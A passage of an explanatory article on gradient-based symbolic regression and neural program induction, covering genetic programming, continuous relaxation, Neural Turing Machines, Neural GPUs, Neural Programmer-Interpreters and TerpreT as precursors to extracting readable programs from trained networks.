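# Gradient-based symbolic regression and neural program induction as precursors to extracting programs from networks

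## Formulas, programs and gradient descent

Gradient-based symbolic regression and neural program induction are machine-learning methods that learn from examples. The first learns a mathematical formula and the second a computer program. Both use neural networks, which are large functions whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. They set the weights by gradient descent, which calculates how the error on the examples would change if each weight moved slightly, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. Researchers have developed these methods since the mid-2010s. More recent work, including MIPS (2024) and the Discrete Transformer (2026), draws on them to turn trained networks into executable code so that people can read what the networks have learned.

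### Learning a formula, learning a program

Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits numerical data. Ordinary regression starts from a fixed form, such as a straight line, and adjusts its slope and height, whereas symbolic regression must also find the form. For example, Mars orbits the Sun at 1.524 times the Earth's distance and takes 1.881 years, while Jupiter orbits at 5.203 times the Earth's distance and takes 11.86 years. From a table of such pairs, a symbolic regression program should find $P = \sqrt{a^3}$, where $P$ is the orbital period in years and $a$ is the distance from the Sun relative to the Earth's. The formula gives 1.881 for Mars and 11.87 for Jupiter. This is Kepler's third law, and Cranmer (2023) recounts in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* that Kepler found it himself in thirty years of Tycho Brahe's observations.

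Virgolin and Pissis (2022), in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*, state the problem formally. The user first chooses an operator set: functions such as addition or sine, the variables, perhaps some constants. Every formula that one can build by plugging these into one another belongs to the search space $\mathcal{F}$. The task is to find

$$f^{\star} = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \mathcal{L}(\mathbf{y}, f(\mathbf{x})),$$

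where $\mathbf{x}$ stands for the inputs, $\mathbf{y}$ for the measured outputs and $\mathcal{L}$ for a measure of error, such as the mean squared difference.

The corresponding task for code is program synthesis from examples, which means finding an explicit program that maps given inputs to given outputs. The most widely known system, according to *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis* (2018), is FlashFill in Microsoft Excel. *RobustFill* (2017) applied neural networks to the same problem. In one of its examples, "Steve P. Green" must become "Green, Steve". One program that does this takes the last word, adds a comma and a space, and appends the first word. The user can then run the program on the rest of the column.

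In neural program induction, a network learns to behave like a program without ever writing it out. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) formalises the task as predicting the output for a new input from some input-output pairs, with no access to the program's text in training or in use. *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis* (2018) warns that guarantees of correctness are far harder to establish for such a model. *RobustFill* illustrates the difference. When a network writes out candidate programs, a computer can run each one on the examples and keep the first that reproduces them all, which is likely to work on new inputs too. An induction network produces only the answer, such as "Green, Steve", letter by letter, so there is no program to check. Parisotto, Mohamed and colleagues (2016), in *Neuro-Symbolic Program Synthesis*, add that the induction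 networks of the time took a lot of computation to train and had to be trained afresh for every task. The advantage of induction is that nobody needs to design a programming language first, which *RobustFill* considers attractive where real-world examples are plentiful.

### Why the search is hard

The number of candidates grows exponentially with length. With $n$ symbols and $k$ places there are $n^k$ sequences, so eight symbols and ten places give more than a billion. If each instruction comes from a set of twenty, there are about ten trillion possible ten-instruction programs.

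Many of these sequences are nonsense or duplicates, and for short formulas a computer can check all the rest. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022), in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, did this for formulas in one variable built from eight symbols: the variable, a free constant, the reciprocal, the four arithmetic operations and powers. Up to a length of ten symbols, they found 5.2 million well-formed expressions, which came to 134,234 distinct formulas after they merged equivalent ones. Ten symbols allow only fairly simple formulas, since a straight line with free slope and intercept already takes five. Each free constant must also be fitted numerically, because it can take any real value.

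A cleverer algorithm probably cannot avoid the explosion in general. Virgolin and Pissis proved that symbolic regression is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every instance in a time that grows only polynomially with its size, unless many other notoriously hard problems also have fast solutions. Their proof uses a simple case in which formulas can only add variables together and the data consist of a single row. For example, if the inputs are 6, 9 and 20 and the output is 43, a formula with zero error exists only if some combination of sixes, nines and twenties adds up to 43 (none does). Deciding whether such a combination exists for arbitrary numbers is a known hard problem, and it is a special case of symbolic regression.

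Even in a complete search, the best-scoring formula need not be the law that produced the data. Bartlett and colleagues applied a complete search to measurements of the expansion of the universe and found about 40 formulas that describe the data more compactly than the Friedmann equation, which standard cosmology uses.

### Genetic programming

The older answer to the explosion is a search that imitates natural selection. In genetic programming, which John Koza made popular around 1990, each candidate formula is a tree with operations at the branching points and variables and constants at the tips. The algorithm starts with a population of random trees and repeatedly changes them. Mutation alters one tree at random, for example by turning a plus into a times, and crossover swaps branches between two trees. Formulas that fit the data better are more likely to survive and be copied.

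Eureqa, a program that Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson developed at Cornell University and released in 2009, brought the method to many scientists. In the work behind it, described in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (Schmidt and Lipson, 2009), they tracked the motion of pendulums and of carts on springs and searched for equations relating the measured quantities. For each system, the search returned about ten equations, each the most accurate found at its size. For the double pendulum, accuracy jumped at one size and hardly improved in larger equations. The equation at the jump was the exact law of energy conservation. On 32 processor cores, the search took a few minutes for the simplest system and 30 hours for the double pendulum. They report that, in the worst case, the time grows exponentially with the complexity of the law.

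Researchers disagree about how much physics the user supplies without noticing. Schmidt and Lipson wrote that the algorithm had no prior knowledge of physics, but Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*, challenged the claim that its scoring rule contains no physical assumptions. The original experiments show how much the user's choices affect the result. The search found that a pendulum moves on a circle when it was given only positions, and found energy laws when it was also given velocities. When the experimenters removed sine and cosine from the operator set, it returned a polynomial that approximates the cosine. Such a polynomial is accurate near the angles it was fitted on but fails at much larger ones, so a formula built from the wrong operators can fit the training data well and still extrapolate poorly beyond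 its range.

PySR, which Cranmer first released in 2020, is a free successor. By default it evolves 40 separate populations of 1,000 formulas. At each step it draws twelve formulas at random from one population, usually picks the fittest, and replaces the population's oldest member with a mutated copy of the one it picked. Replacing the oldest rather than the worst keeps the population from settling too early on one kind of formula. Good formulas also migrate between populations. PySR periodically simplifies its formulas algebraically and tunes their constants with a standard numerical optimiser. It delays simplifying because a formula that reduces to zero, such as $x \cdot x - x \cdot x$, could become $x \cdot x - x \cdot y$ with one more mutation.

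The output is again a list of the most accurate formula at each level of complexity, measured by default as the number of nodes in the tree. *GESR* (2026), a newer genetic-programming method, describes this as minimising error and complexity together, which yields a Pareto front, where no formula beats another on both counts. A different measure of complexity puts different formulas on the front, and *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (2025) calls the choice of measure largely arbitrary. The same overview objects that a random search may have missed any number of better formulas.

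PySR is nevertheless hard for neural methods to beat. Cranmer tested six programs on nine historical laws, using noisy or original data and giving each program five runs of up to an hour per law. PySR recovered seven of the laws in every run, but never recovered Planck's law or the Rydberg formula. The two purely neural methods, an Equation Learner and a transformer pre-trained on billions of synthetic formulas, recovered none. However, Cranmer wrote PySR and judged the matches by eye. In addition, 29 of the Equation Learner's 45 runs ended without a usable formula, perhaps partly because the installation was unfamiliar. Aldeia (2025), in *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression*, lists among the weaknesses of genetic programming constants that are difficult to optimise and formulas that grow longer than they need to.

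### Making a choice differentiable

A mutation is a random change that may or may not help, whereas a gradient gives a direction of improvement for every weight at once, which makes it possible to train networks with millions of weights. But gradients exist only for quantities that vary smoothly, and the choice between operators such as plus and times is discrete.

Continuous relaxation removes the obstacle by replacing the choice with a weighted mixture of all the options. Petersen (2022), in *Learning with Differentiable Algorithms*, develops the idea for whole algorithms, among them sorting procedures and networks of logic gates. For a single choice the usual tool is the softmax function. Each option $i$ has an adjustable score $s_i$, and its share of the mixture is

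$$w_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Suppose the options are $x + y$, $x \times y$ and $x - y$, with scores 2, 1 and 0, and the inputs are $x = 3$ and $y = 2$. The three operations alone would give 5, 6 and 1. The mixture gives:

| Temperature | Share of $x + y$ | Share of $x \times y$ | Share of $x - y$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.402 | 0.329 | 0.269 | 4.25 |
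| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 4.88 |
| 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00005 | 5.01 |

At the high temperature, every option still affects the output noticeably. The derivative of the output with respect to subtraction's score is −0.175, so gradient descent can shift weight back to subtraction if that fits the data better. At the low temperature the derivative is only −0.0009, which makes subtraction practically impossible to recover. Temperature annealing therefore starts at a high temperature, so that gradient descent can still switch between options, and lowers it during training until one option has nearly all the weight. Discretisation then rounds the largest weight to 1 and the others to 0, which changes the output from 5.01 to exactly 5.

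Rounding can also fail. Suppose the examples come from a program that returns $x$. None of the three operations does that, but half of $x + y$ plus half of $x - y$ equals $x$ for every input. This mixture has zero error, so gradient descent stays there, even if the program may have two steps and could therefore use the exact solution $(x + y) - y$. Annealing does not help, because equal scores give equal shares at any temperature. Rounding keeps only one of the two operations, so for the inputs above the program returns 5 or 1 instead of 3. Training can also get stuck. *Neural Programmer* (2015), an early system that learned by gradient descent which operations from a given list to apply to a table, was difficult to train until its developers added random noise to the gradients.

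Gumbel-softmax sampling makes such mixtures less comfortable. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, start from a known trick for drawing one option at random with probabilities $\pi_i$: add a random number $g_i$ from the Gumbel distribution to each $\log \pi_i$ and take the largest sum. Taking the largest has no useful gradient, so they put the sums through a softmax instead:

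$$y_i = \frac{\exp((\log \pi_i + g_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau)}.$$

As the temperature $\tau$ approaches zero, each draw approaches a choice of a single option. In the example of the program that returns $x$, a draw then comes out close to 5 or close to 1, so the half-and-half solution no longer has zero error. Low temperatures also make the gradients vary widely from draw to draw, so Jang and colleagues start at a high temperature and lower it to a small value above zero. A "straight-through" variant uses the rounded choice to compute the output and the soft one to compute the gradient. The method beat earlier gradient estimators in their experiments on images of handwritten digits, but they did not test it on programs.

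The sparsity penalty keeps the formula short. Without it, a network that can use every operation on every input tends to use a little of each, which gives an accurate but unreadable formula. The penalty is a term such as $\lambda \sum_i |w_i|$ added to the training error, where the $w_i$ are here the network's connection weights and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. For a single weight that would equal $a$ if fitted to the data alone, minimising $(w - a)^2 + \lambda|w|$ moves the weight towards zero by $\lambda/2$, stopping if it reaches zero. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a weight of 0.05 becomes zero and a weight of 3 becomes 2.9. The penalty removes weak terms but also shrinks strong ones, which then need refitting without it. If $\lambda$ is too large, the penalty also removes terms that belong in the formula.

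### Where the program ends up

These techniques differ in where the learned formula or program ends up after training. It can stay in the weights. For example, a Neural Turing Machine, a network with a separate memory that it can read and write, may learn to copy a list, but it does not produce the copying program as text. A user can only run the network on more lists or study its inner workings.

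The program can also be the network's own structure. The units of an Equation Learner are operations such as sine and multiplication, so the connections that survive the sparsity penalty can be read as a formula. Other examples are Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a curve on each connection, and TerpreT, a language in which each instruction of an unknown program is a relaxed choice like the one in the table. Whether the final program is correct then depends on the rounding.

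Deep Symbolic Regression instead uses a network to write the formula one symbol at a time. Anyone can test the formula against the data without understanding the network, but the formula describes only the data and doesn't explain how the network works.

Finally, researchers can train an ordinary network first and fit a formula or program to it afterwards. Symbolic distillation does this with formulas and MIPS with Python code, while the Discrete Transformer also uses an architecture designed to make extraction easier. Because the aim is to explain the network, matching its outputs is not enough, since two different programs can give the same outputs on every input tested. The extracted program must also be faithful, meaning that it matches what the network computes internally.

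## Neural Turing Machines and other networks that keep the program in their weights

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and stores information from earlier items in a fixed-length list of numbers. The standard kind, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), can learn to repeat short sequences but fails on sequences longer than those it trained on. A programmer would store the items in memory and write a loop that steps through them. In *Neural Turing Machines*, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) built a network that can learn to do this from examples. Several other designs followed within two years, differing mainly in how the network computes and what the researchers supply during training.

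### A memory that gradients can pass through

A Neural Turing Machine consists of a controller and a memory. The controller is a neural network that receives an input and produces an output at each step. The memory is a matrix $\mathbf{M}_t$ with $N$ rows, and each row holds a vector of numbers. The controller reads and writes through "heads", a name borrowed from the Turing machine, whose head stands over one cell of a tape. Graves and colleagues relaxed this discrete choice of a cell: each head has a weighting $w_t$ over all the rows, made of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. A read returns the weighted average of the rows,

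$$\mathbf{r}_t = \sum_i w_t(i)\,\mathbf{M}_t(i).$$

A write first erases and then adds:

$$\mathbf{M}_t(i) = \mathbf{M}_{t-1}(i)\,[\mathbf{1} - w_t(i)\,\mathbf{e}_t] + w_t(i)\,\mathbf{a}_t.$$

The controller outputs the erase vector $\mathbf{e}_t$, whose entries lie between 0 and 1, and the vector $\mathbf{a}_t$ to be added. If one row has all the weight and every entry of $\mathbf{e}_t$ is 1, then $\mathbf{a}_t$ replaces that row and the other rows stay unchanged.

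The weighting comes from four operations in a row. In the first, addressing by content, the controller outputs a key $\mathbf{k}_t$, and the machine compares it with every row:

$$w^c_t(i) = \frac{\exp(\beta_t K[\mathbf{k}_t, \mathbf{M}_t(i)])}{\sum_j \exp(\beta_t K[\mathbf{k}_t, \mathbf{M}_t(j)])}.$$

Here $K$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The formula is a softmax with the key strength $\beta_t$ as its inverse temperature. If three rows have similarities 0.9, 0.3 and 0, a strength of 1 gives them weights of 0.51, 0.28 and 0.21, while a strength of 10 gives the first row a weight of 0.997.

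Interpolation then mixes this result with the head's previous weighting, using a gate $g_t$ between 0 and 1:

$$w^g_t = g_t\,w^c_t + (1 - g_t)\,w_{t-1}.$$

With $g_t = 1$ the head jumps to the row that matches the key, and with $g_t = 0$ it stays where it was. Next, the shift moves the weighting along the memory. The controller outputs weights $s_t$ for the allowed moves, for example one row back, none, or one row forward, and

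$$\tilde{w}_t(i) = \sum_j w^g_t(j)\,s_t(i - j),$$

where the row after the last is the first again. An imprecise shift blurs the weighting. With weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 on the three moves, a head that starts on a single row has at most 0.8 of its weight on any row after one step, and about 0.2 after twenty. The last operation, sharpening, counteracts this by raising each weight to a power $\gamma_t \geq 1$ and rescaling:

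$$w_t(i) = \frac{\tilde{w}_t(i)^{\gamma_t}}{\sum_j \tilde{w}_t(j)^{\gamma_t}}.$$

A power of 3 turns the 0.8 back into 0.996.

Content addressing finds an item from an approximate copy of it, while location addressing steps through a list regardless of what the items are. The Discrete Transformer later uses the same distinction to label its attention heads.

### Copying a list

In the copy task, the network receives a sequence of random eight-bit vectors followed by an end marker, and must then output the sequence without any further input. Graves and colleagues summarised in pseudocode what they believed the trained network was doing. If every weighting falls on exactly one row, their procedure copies three vectors A, B and C like this:

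| Step | Input | Gate | Shift | Row | Memory | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0 | 1 | write A | |
| 2 | B | 0 | +1 | 2 | write B | |
| 3 | C | 0 | +1 | 3 | write C | |
| 4 | end marker | | | | | |
| 5 | none | 1 | 0 | 1 | read A | A |
| 6 | none | 0 | +1 | 2 | read B | B |
| 7 | none | 0 | +1 | 3 | read C | C |

In steps 1 and 5 the head uses content to find the starting row. All other moves go one row forward from the previous position, so the procedure doesn't depend on the length of the list.

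That makes length generalisation possible: correct results on inputs longer than any in the training data. Graves and colleagues trained the network to copy sequences of 1 to 20 vectors and showed its output for lengths 10, 20, 30, 50 and 120. It made very few mistakes up to 50. At 120, it made a few more and repeated one vector, putting all the later ones one place too late. The memory had only 128 rows, so the network would have overwritten the beginning of much longer sequences. An LSTM copied up to 20 vectors almost perfectly but failed on longer sequences, even though it had 1.35 million weights and the smaller of the two Neural Turing Machines had only 17,162.

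The pseudocode came from plots of one test sequence. They show the vectors the network added to memory, the vectors it read back, and the head's weighting at each step. Nearly all the weight lay on a single row at each step, and the head moved along the memory one row at a time. During output, the head visited the same rows in the same order and read back what it had written.

For other tasks, the plots suggested less obvious procedures. In one, the network received a list of items, then one of those items again, and had to output the item that followed it in the list. Graves and colleagues inferred that the network stored a compressed summary after each item, computed the same summary for the repeated item, found the match by content and moved to the next row. In a sorting task, they guessed that the network used each vector's priority to determine where to write it. They fitted a straight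 line from priorities to rows, and its predictions closely matched the actual write locations.

These plots show where the network writes and reads, but the rules that produce the keys, gates and shifts remain in the controller's weights. The pseudocode is also only approximately right, because the network outputs a vector twice at length 120 and a program that followed the pseudocode exactly would not. The plots also leave out the internal memory of an LSTM controller. A feedforward controller carries nothing over from one step to the next, so it has to keep everything in the visible memory, and Graves and colleagues found it usually easier to interpret.

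Neural Turing Machines are hard to train because gradient descent has to work backwards through a long chain of steps. Aleš (2016) adds in *Neural Turing Machines: Convergence of Copy Tasks* that they scale badly because each step accesses the whole memory. He still obtained highly accurate copies of sequences six times as long as those used in training. In 2016 Graves and a larger team published a successor, the Differentiable Neural Computer, which has a dynamic external memory.

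### The Neural GPU

Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, shortened the chain by updating the whole memory at once. They named their network after graphics processing units, the chips that carry out many calculations in parallel. A Neural GPU writes the complete input into a grid of cells, with four cells for each input symbol and 24 numbers in each cell. It then repeatedly computes a new grid from the old grid $s$:

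$$s_{\text{new}} = u \odot s + (1 - u) \odot \tanh(U * (r \odot s) + B).$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two grids. The star denotes a convolution, which computes a new value for each cell from that cell and its neighbours, using the same weights $U$ everywhere. Training sets both $U$ and the constant $B$. The gates $u$ and $r$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the grid in a similar way. Where $u$ is 1, the old value stays, and where it is 0, a new one replaces it. The gate $r$ controls how much of the old grid enters the new value. The network applies two such updates per step and takes $n$ steps for an input of $n$ symbols. It resembles a cellular automaton, such as Conway's Game of Life, in which simple local rules act on all cells at once.

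The network applies the same weights to every cell at every step, so about 30,000 weights are enough for inputs of any length. To add 5 and 14, it receives "1010+0111", in binary with the least significant digit first, and must return "11001", which is 19. Kaiser and Sutskever trained it on numbers of up to 20 bits and found no errors when they tested addition and multiplication on numbers of up to 2,000 bits. An LSTM with an attention mechanism, which lets it read any part of the input, added 73 per cent of 25-bit pairs correctly and no 100-bit pairs.

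These figures describe the best of 729 training runs with different settings and random starting weights. Usually only a few of the runs worked at 2,000 bits. Multiplication also depended on relaxing the rule that every step must use the same weights. Training begins with several separate sets of weights, for example six, which the network uses in turn. A growing penalty on the differences between them gradually makes them equal. Without this, the network had trouble fitting even the training examples. Freivalds and Liepins (2017), in *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, later cut the training for binary multiplication from 30,000 steps to 800. All their trained models handled inputs 100 times longer than the training examples with less than 1 per cent error.

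A Neural GPU is harder to inspect than a Neural Turing Machine because it has no head positions to plot. Kaiser and Sutskever published a video that shows the numbers in the grid as shades of grey. When the task is to output a sequence twice, viewers can see part of the pattern move along the grid at each step. For addition and multiplication, they offer nothing comparable to the pseudocode for copying.

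### Choosing among fixed modules

Kurach, Andrychowicz and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural Random-Access Machines*, gave their network 14 fixed modules as ready-made instructions, including addition, subtraction, comparison, minimum, and reading and writing memory. The machine also has a few registers, each holding an integer. Training adjusts only the controller, which outputs a circuit at each step. The circuit determines which registers or earlier modules feed each module, and which results go back into the registers.

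To make these selections differentiable, the machine treats every integer as a probability distribution. A module $m$ with uncertain inputs $A$ and $B$ gives the result $c$ with probability

$$P(m(A,B) = c) = \sum_{a,b\,:\,m(a,b) = c} P(A = a)\,P(B = b).$$

If a register is equally likely to hold 1 or 2, adding 3 gives 4 or 5 with equal probability. The controller receives only the probability that each register holds zero, which prevents it from solving the task without the modules. After training, Kurach and colleagues discretised the machine so that all values became definite integers.

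The resulting circuits are readable. In one copying example, the memory begins with 6, 2, 10, 6, 8, 9. The first 6 is the address to which the machine must copy the other five numbers, and addresses count from 0. The first step stores the offset 5 in a register. From the second step on, the machine uses the same circuit at every step. It reads the number at the current address, writes it at that address plus 5, and advances the address by one every second step. The 2 at address 1 goes to address 6, the 10 at address 2 to address 7, and so on. The circuit also contains a minimum operation that a programmer would probably have left out, but it has no effect until the copying is finished.

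Kurach and colleagues checked by hand the circuits for copying and for adding 1 to every element of a list, and found both correct at any length if the machine has enough steps. With a feedforward controller, a user can list the whole program, because each input to the controller always produces the same circuit, and four registers that are each zero or non-zero give only 16 possible inputs. This nearly answers the common objection that such networks output no program. TerpreT addresses that objection more directly.

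The approach failed on harder tasks. Kurach and colleagues trained the machine on four tasks that involved following linked lists, merging sorted lists and walking through search trees. Training errors were at most 1 per cent, but after discretisation the error on each task was 70 per cent or more. For these tasks, the rounded circuit is not the program the network runs, so reading it would be misleading. Training was also unreliable. Even with the best settings, only about 11 per cent of training runs from random starting points reached zero error, and only about 1 per cent did so without noise added to the gradients.

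### Learning from a worked solution

These three designs learn from inputs and correct outputs alone. *Neural Programmer-Interpreters* (Reed and de Freitas, 2015) instead trains a network on execution traces, which list every step of a correct solution. The network stores subprograms as vectors in a memory and runs them all with a single LSTM. At each step, the LSTM receives the current subprogram, its arguments and an observation, such as the digits under four pointers on a scratch pad. It outputs which subprogram to call next, with which arguments, and whether to return to the caller. While a subprogram runs, a stack stores its caller's state, as in an ordinary programming language.

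To add 96 and 125, the main program ADD calls ADD1, which adds the digits in the rightmost column. Since 6 + 5 = 11, it writes a 1 and calls CARRY, which marks a 1 in the next column. LSHIFT then moves the pointers one column to the left. The second cycle adds 9 + 2 + 1 = 12, so it writes a 2 and carries again. The third cycle writes the leading 2 of 221.

Traces contain much more information than answers do, so the network needs few examples. With eight traces it sorted lists of 20 digits almost perfectly, while a plain LSTM needed more than 250 examples to sort well. After training on sums of up to 20 digits, it added numbers of 3,000 digits without error. Sorting did not extend as far, because when Reed and de Freitas trained the network on lists of up to 20 numbers, it began to fail at a length of 60.

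The traces helped explain this failure. From length 60 on, the pointers swept across the list for the wrong number of steps, which suggests a problem with counting. A reader can follow every call in a trace because Reed and de Freitas chose the subprograms and their names. But the reader cannot see the rule by which the LSTM chooses the next call, so a correct trace for one list does not guarantee a correct trace for another. The network learned bubble sort and column addition from traces generated by programs its trainers had written, so it did not discover these algorithms itself.

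### Carries that random tests miss

A network can pass thousands of random tests and still not have learned the algorithm. Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, trained Neural GPUs that added more than 99 per cent of random pairs of long numbers correctly. But the same networks often failed on sums that carry a 1 across many digits, such as 9,999,999 + 1.

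Random tests almost never contain such sums. In random binary numbers, the probability that a bit carries over $k$ places is $2^{-k}$, which is about one in a million for 20 places. Even among sums of 2,000-bit numbers, at most about one in 500 contains a carry that long. The binary networks typically failed beyond 20 places. In decimal addition, the probability falls tenfold with each place, and most networks became unreliable after six places. In both cases, the networks could handle carries about as long as those in the random examples they had learned from.

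Price and colleagues then added long carries to the training data. Since the training numbers had 20 digits, no carry could exceed 20 places. The networks usually learned to handle carries of that length, but not of 30. Of 1,121 decimal networks that differed only in their random seed, 94 per cent exceeded a 50 per cent error rate at carries of seven to nine digits, while 5.5 per cent stayed below it until carries reached at least 33 digits. The best network reached 112 digits. By a rough extrapolation, finding a network that could handle 1,000-digit carries would take 200 million training runs.

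Networks trained to multiply had similar gaps. One kind had an error rate below 1 per cent on random 100-digit numbers and correctly multiplied 2 by 2, but gave a wrong answer when 99 zeros preceded each 2. One network of this kind failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single digits padded this way. Different networks failed on different pairs, so averaging several networks removes these errors. Averaging does not help with long carries, because all the networks failed on them.

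Kaiser and Sutskever's best networks may still have handled long carries, since a few networks in the larger experiment carried much further than the rest. But the error-free tests at 2,000 bits don't establish this, because a test on random numbers cannot distinguish those few networks from the others. Nobody could settle the question by reading the carrying rule from the grid, either.

### Proof through recursion

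Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, addressed the same weakness with the Neural Programmer-Interpreter. They left the architecture almost unchanged and rewrote the training traces so that programs call themselves.

In the original traces, ADD loops over all the columns within a single call. The LSTM's internal state therefore depends on every step since the first column, and a longer sum can produce a state that no test has covered. In the recursive version, ADD adds one column, moves the pointers and calls itself on the remaining columns. Each call starts with the state reset to zero, so the state doesn't depend on how many columns have been added before.

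The reset also makes a proof possible. Each call takes a limited number of steps, and each observation contains one of a limited number of digit combinations. Only a finite set $V$ of step sequences can then occur, however long the numbers are. Cai and colleagues construct $V$ from a correct reference program $P$ and check that the network $M$ takes the same next step in every case:

$$M(i) = P(i) \quad \text{for all } i \in V.$$

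If this holds, the network adds numbers of any length correctly, because a longer sum is a longer chain of calls that have already been checked. The check for addition took 20,181 sums, which cover every possible transition between two neighbouring columns. For quicksort, a sorting method, one list of ten numbers was enough. The network receives only the result of each comparison and a few facts about its pointers, so very few different situations can arise. The trained networks for addition, quicksort, a version of bubble sort and an ordering task on graphs passed all their checks.

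The gain over ordinary traces was largest for sorting. After training on lists of two numbers, the original kind of network bubble-sorted 6.7 per cent of three-number lists correctly, while the recursive kind correctly sorted every list tested, up to 90 numbers long. For quicksort, after training on four lists of five numbers, the original kind's accuracy fell to 20 per cent on lists of 22 numbers and to zero on lists of 70, while the recursive kind again made no errors.

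Cai and colleagues argue that neural programs need recursion to generalise. Their addition experiment is weaker evidence for this, because the network without recursion also added 5,000-digit numbers. However, that network came with no proof that it would generalise, and it did worse with very little training data. When both networks were trained on just five one-digit sums, only the recursive one could add long numbers composed of those sums.

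This proof is stronger than any of the earlier evidence, and it does not require anyone to understand the LSTM's weights. However, listing the cases in $V$ requires a correct program, so the proof can only show that the network imitates a known algorithm. For addition, it also assumes that both numbers have the same number of digits and no leading zeros, though Cai and colleagues say they could remove both assumptions. If the inputs were images of digits, the set of cases could be infinite and the method would not apply.

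### Learned execution in 2025 and 2026

Research on networks that execute programs has since moved from these special designs to large language models. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) traces the change from early systems, including the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Its main recent example is Code World Model (2025), a language model with 32 billion weights. FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, trained it on execution traces from more than 120 million Python functions, as well as from software repositories and programming contests. A neural debugger goes further by predicting the program's state after a debugging command, such as running to a chosen line or entering a function.

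Code World Model's traces resemble those of Reed and de Freitas, but the task is different. A Neural Turing Machine has to learn the procedure and store it in its weights, whereas Code World Model is given Python code and predicts what happens when it runs. Anyone can read that code and check the prediction by running the code in an ordinary Python interpreter.

*Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* continues the work on learning the procedure itself. Its model represents a program as a list of tokens and executes them one at a time with the same small network. It makes its choices by Gumbel-softmax sampling. Sharing one network across all steps is meant to keep the model from overfitting to the program lengths in the training data, the same kind of dependence on length that recursion removed for addition. Training determines what each token does, so a person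 who reads the list still has to work out what the tokens mean.

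## TerpreT and the recovery of source code by gradient descent

A Neural Turing Machine can learn to copy a list, but people have to infer the copying program from plots. In *TerpreT*, Gaunt, Kushman and colleagues (2016) asked whether gradient descent could instead produce ordinary source code with instructions, loops and if statements. They also asked how gradient descent compares with the search methods that programming-language researchers already used for this task.

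### A program as a set of unknowns

TerpreT is a language for describing such problems. A TerpreT model lists the unknowns that make up the program, each with a finite range of values, and describes an interpreter that computes outputs from inputs once those values are chosen. The user adds examples, and a solver looks for values that reproduce them.

In the simplest model, the interpreter fills a tape of five binary cells. It computes each new cell from the two before it, using a table with one entry for each of the four pairs of bits. This table is the program, so there are 16 possible programs. Suppose the tape starts with 1, 0 and the last cell must be 1. A table that computes OR fits, because it produces the tape 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. A table that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, produces 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and is ruled out. Eight of the 16 tables fit, so one example is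 not enough to identify the program.

Larger models work the same way. In the assembly model, each line has an unknown instruction, unknown registers and an unknown line to jump to. In one task, the first memory cell contains a number $k$ and the next cells contain an array. The program must replace $k$ with element $k$ of the array, counting from 0. Five lines are enough:

```
r0 = ZERO
r1 = READ r0
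r1 = INC r1
r1 = READ r1
WRITE r0 r1
```

If the memory contains 2, 4, 3, 1, 0, this program reads the 2 at address 0, adds 1 to get 3, reads the 1 at address 3 and writes it to address 0. A person can read, run and edit such a program without studying any network. Finding it is hard because the model allows about 25 trillion programs of this length.

### Running an uncertain program

For gradient descent, TerpreT gives each unknown a probability distribution over its values, which a softmax computes from adjustable scores. The interpreter then works with distributions, as the modules of Neural Random-Access Machines do. For example, if two bits equal 1 with probabilities $p$ and $q$, their XOR equals 1 with probability

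$$P = p(1-q) + q(1-p).$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.2$ this gives 0.74. At the end of a run, each possible output has a probability, and training minimises

$$L = -\sum_o \log \mu_o(x_o^*),$$

where $\mu_o(x_o^*)$ is the probability of the correct value for output $o$. If every unknown settles on one value and the loss is zero, the result is a program that reproduces all the examples.

The formula for $P$ treats the two bits as independent, but they may be dependent. Suppose a bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the program copies it into a second register. The two bits are always equal, so their XOR is always 0, but the relaxed interpreter gives the XOR equal probability of being 0 or 1. Tracking all such dependencies exactly would amount to trying every program, so Gaunt and colleagues accept the error.

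XOR also shows how the gradient can disappear. The derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial p} = 1 - 2q, \qquad \frac{\partial P}{\partial q} = 1 - 2p.$$

At $p = q = \tfrac{1}{2}$ both are zero, so gradient descent stays there whether the correct output is 0 or 1. This point is not a local optimum, as the formula shows when rewritten as

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2} - 2\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

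Moving $p$ and $q$ in the same direction lowers $P$, and moving them in opposite directions raises it, so this point is a saddle. A little random noise is enough to move $p$ and $q$ away from it, but progress is slow at first because the derivatives nearby are small. At $p = q = 0.51$, each is only −0.02.

### Twelve tasks, four solvers

TerpreT can also pass the same problem to three other solvers. One is an integer-programming solver, which treats the interpreter's rules as linear constraints on the probabilities and requires the program's unknowns to take definite values. Without that requirement it runs faster but may return fractions that don't correspond to any program. Another is Microsoft's Z3, an SMT solver, which searches for values that make one large logical formula true.

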